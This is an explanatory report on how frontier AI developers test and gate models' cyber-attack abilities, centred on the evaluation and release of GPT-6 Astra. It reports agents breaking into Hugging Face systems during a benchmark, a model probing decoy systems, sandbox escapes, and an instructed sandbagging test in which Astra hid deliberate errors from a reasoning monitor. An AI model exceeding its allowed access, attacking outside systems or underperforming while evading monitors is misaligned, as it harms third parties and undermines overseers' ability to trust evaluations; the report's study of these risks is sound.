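The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and provides for risk reports and external review. Anthropic reports its cyber results separately from the evaluations it runs under this policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's latest system card in order. The policy evaluations cover biological threats, autonomy and alignment, and cyber follows in its own section.

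Anthropic manages much of the cyber risk by controlling access to its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organizations that want Mythos, which has looser safeguards, have to apply.

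Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. When a model triggers one, experts assess how close it is to that level. If they think it is still far away and the risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.

Before a release, Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

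### The tests in the system cards

OpenAI used to rely heavily on capture-the-flag challenges. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on one such test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In response, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

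By September, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another test, CVE-Bench, because both had become saturated. It evaluated GPT-6 Astra on four public benchmarks and two internal tests. These are the scores that OpenAI reports for Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that ordinary users face:

| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
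|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, with their fixes | Build an exploit | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 20 flaws in V8 published after Astra's knowledge cutoff | Build an exploit | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, with inputs that trigger them | Build an exploit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 known flaws in browser engines, with hints | Trigger the flaw | 85.4% | 79.1% |
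| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs, without source code | Work out what the program does | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code for 22 targets | Find and exploit a flaw | 45.5% | 4.5% |

OpenAI used the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, which has 183 tasks and none for Linux. A score of 85.4% therefore leaves about 27 tasks unsolved. The current version has 344 tasks. OpenAI also changed the grading. It found that the public grader couldn't determine the cause of a failure accurately enough, so it had another agent investigate.

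Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI presented this score as an achievement in its launch announcement, but warned in the system card that memorized vulnerabilities may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% on recent flaws looks like strong evidence of memorization, but the scoring may explain much of it. On the original benchmark, a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts gains full control. OpenAI describes the results on recent flaws as a rate of successful exploits. If 39.0% is the success rate per attempt, and every flaw is equally hard, five independent attempts would succeed at least once on

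1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92,

or 92% of the flaws. The recent flaws may also be harder, since OpenAI chose only high-severity ones.

Sandbox Bench comes closest to testing how well a model searches unfamiliar code. The model receives the source code of a program and its dependencies, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days, so it can't get the answer from a published record. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. However, every target contains a flaw, and the model needs to find only one way to reach the hidden string.

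None of these six tests requires the model to report as many flaws as possible across a whole repository while the evaluator counts its false alarms. VLoc Bench and CWE-bench aren't among the six. OpenAI has little reason to include such tests for this purpose, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard any number of false leads. Without them, though, a Critical rating provides little information about how useful a model would be to a maintainer.

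Anthropic's tests overlap with OpenAI's. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on the ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found further improvement in Mythos 5.2.

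A model's behavior during a cyber test can also affect a risk rating. In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### How GPT-6 Astra went from test results to release

OpenAI classified and released Astra in less than four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It took these precautions before deciding that Astra was at the Critical level.

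OpenAI then gathered more evidence, including trials on widely used, hardened software. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It could use the web and run up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the search.

In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective barrier. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the defenses in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra found previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

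These trials required Astra to search the source code of large, real programs without being told where a flaw was. They therefore support a claim about its ability to find flaws, which the exploit benchmarks can't do. They don't show how many flaws Astra missed or how many of the possible flaws it identified weren't real.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The threshold doesn't include a score, so OpenAI had to judge whether its results amounted to exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The system card describes success on one browser and one operating system, but doesn't give the total number of targets or failed attempts.

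The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular found that Astra could exploit zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Even so, someone reading the threshold more strictly could have rated Astra below Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A mistaken Critical rating delays a product and inconveniences customers, but a rating that is too low could put a dangerous model into use with weaker safeguards.

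OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Its staff considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial equipment, and a break-in at international financial systems. For each, they assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needed. OpenAI therefore considered uplift at this stage, although it isn't part of the Critical threshold.

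Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't publish a minimum refusal rate for release. It relies on other protections too, including software that screens requests and monitors accounts, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse isn't the share of attacks that would succeed.

The safeguards also had to cover harm a model might do without a malicious user. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that placed decoy systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

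The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders, made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. On September 3, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to add ChatGPT's paying subscribers within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to extend that access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

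Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic, writing that its risk assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions, but wants Anthropic to say what result on its biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether a developer applied the same standard to two models. A fixed score would still require judgment, because if OpenAI had set the limit at 80% on ExploitBench, it would have had to decide how much of Astra's 100% came from memory.

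### Which evidence should count

Some people argue that developers should assume a model is dangerous once it saturates the available tests. A model that solves every task could be slightly better than the test requires or far better, and the test can't show which. If developers waited for proof, the ability would exist before the safeguards did. OpenAI followed this reasoning in 2025, when rising capture-the-flag scores led it to prepare for models reaching its High capability level, and again in August 2026, when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level.

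The main objection is that many models saturate easy tests, including models that can't do much harm. Astra solved nearly all of Irregular's narrow challenges but well under half of those on real products. Treating every model that saturates easy tests as dangerous also hurts defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more disruption at first than it wants in the long run, and says they may interrupt legitimate security work. Saturation is a good reason to run harder tests and take temporary precautions, but it is weak evidence for a particular level of danger.

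Under a stricter view, only success against real, defended targets should count. OpenAI words its threshold this way. A model is unlikely to have memorized a working exploit for an unknown flaw, and anyone with access to the software can check that the exploit works. Success in the browser trial is much better evidence of dangerous ability than a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

But failure on a few real targets is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model could break into 20% of hardened products. An evaluator who tried two of them would see no success

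0.80² = 0.64,

or 64% of the time. With ten products, the evaluator would still see no success about 11% of the time. Each trial can also take days of computing and expert supervision. If OpenAI had stopped the browser trial after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. Outsiders also have to take much of a success on trust, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and details while the flaws may remain unpatched.

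Others argue that what matters is how much more harm people could do with the model, which tests of the model alone don't measure. An uplift study would randomly assign people to attack a test system with or without the model, then compare how many succeed and how long they take. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends developing detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the method and the likely damage, and identifying the steps where AI would help most. A model that finds flaws no better than a good fuzzer might help a beginner a great deal but add little for an experienced criminal group.

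Uplift is difficult to measure without a comparison group. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but they hadn't tried to do the work without it. A cyber study could improve on this by including a comparison group, but recruiting people with the right skills would take time, and a newer model might appear before the results.

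Uplift studies also become less informative as models need less human help. In OpenAI's trials, Astra received no ideas from the experts supervising it. A study that paired Astra with beginners might mainly measure whether they knew to give it a clear goal and leave it running. Success on real targets is better evidence of what an attacker could do with such a model. An uplift study would be more useful for a model that finds flaws but needs a person to exploit them.

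### What outside evaluators can check

Developers choose which tests to report and decide what the results mean, even though they earn money from a release. They are also limited in which models they can compare. OpenAI can compare Astra with its own earlier models, but usually can't test a competitor's model with the safeguards off. An outside evaluator such as AISI can give models from competing companies the same private tasks under the same conditions, as it did when comparing open-weight and closed models.

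Outsiders can also notice problems with a model as customers receive it. When AISI tested how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, it found that OpenAI's service didn't consistently provide summaries of that reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A developer that reads the full reasoning might not notice this, but it would matter to an outside organization that relied on the summaries to detect misuse.

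Private tests reduce the chance that a developer has tuned a model to the questions, but they don't prevent a model from deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with almost all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol.

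Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. Low scores are therefore less trustworthy than high ones, since a model can fail on purpose but can't fake a working exploit. Outside evaluators face the same problem, often with less access to the model's reasoning.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access and time. AISI's contribution to the Astra system card covered monitoring, not cyber skill, and AISI did not have enough testing time to finish some of the planned work. In December, three months after Astra's release, AISI published the model's results on its hardened network. Those results could inform defenders and later safeguards, but they came too late to affect the original release decision.

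Governments have even less influence over a model that people can download, because no developer can add safeguards to copies that others already have. The US and UK institutes tested what Kimi K3 could do, and their results are most useful for helping defenders decide which attacks to prepare for and how soon.
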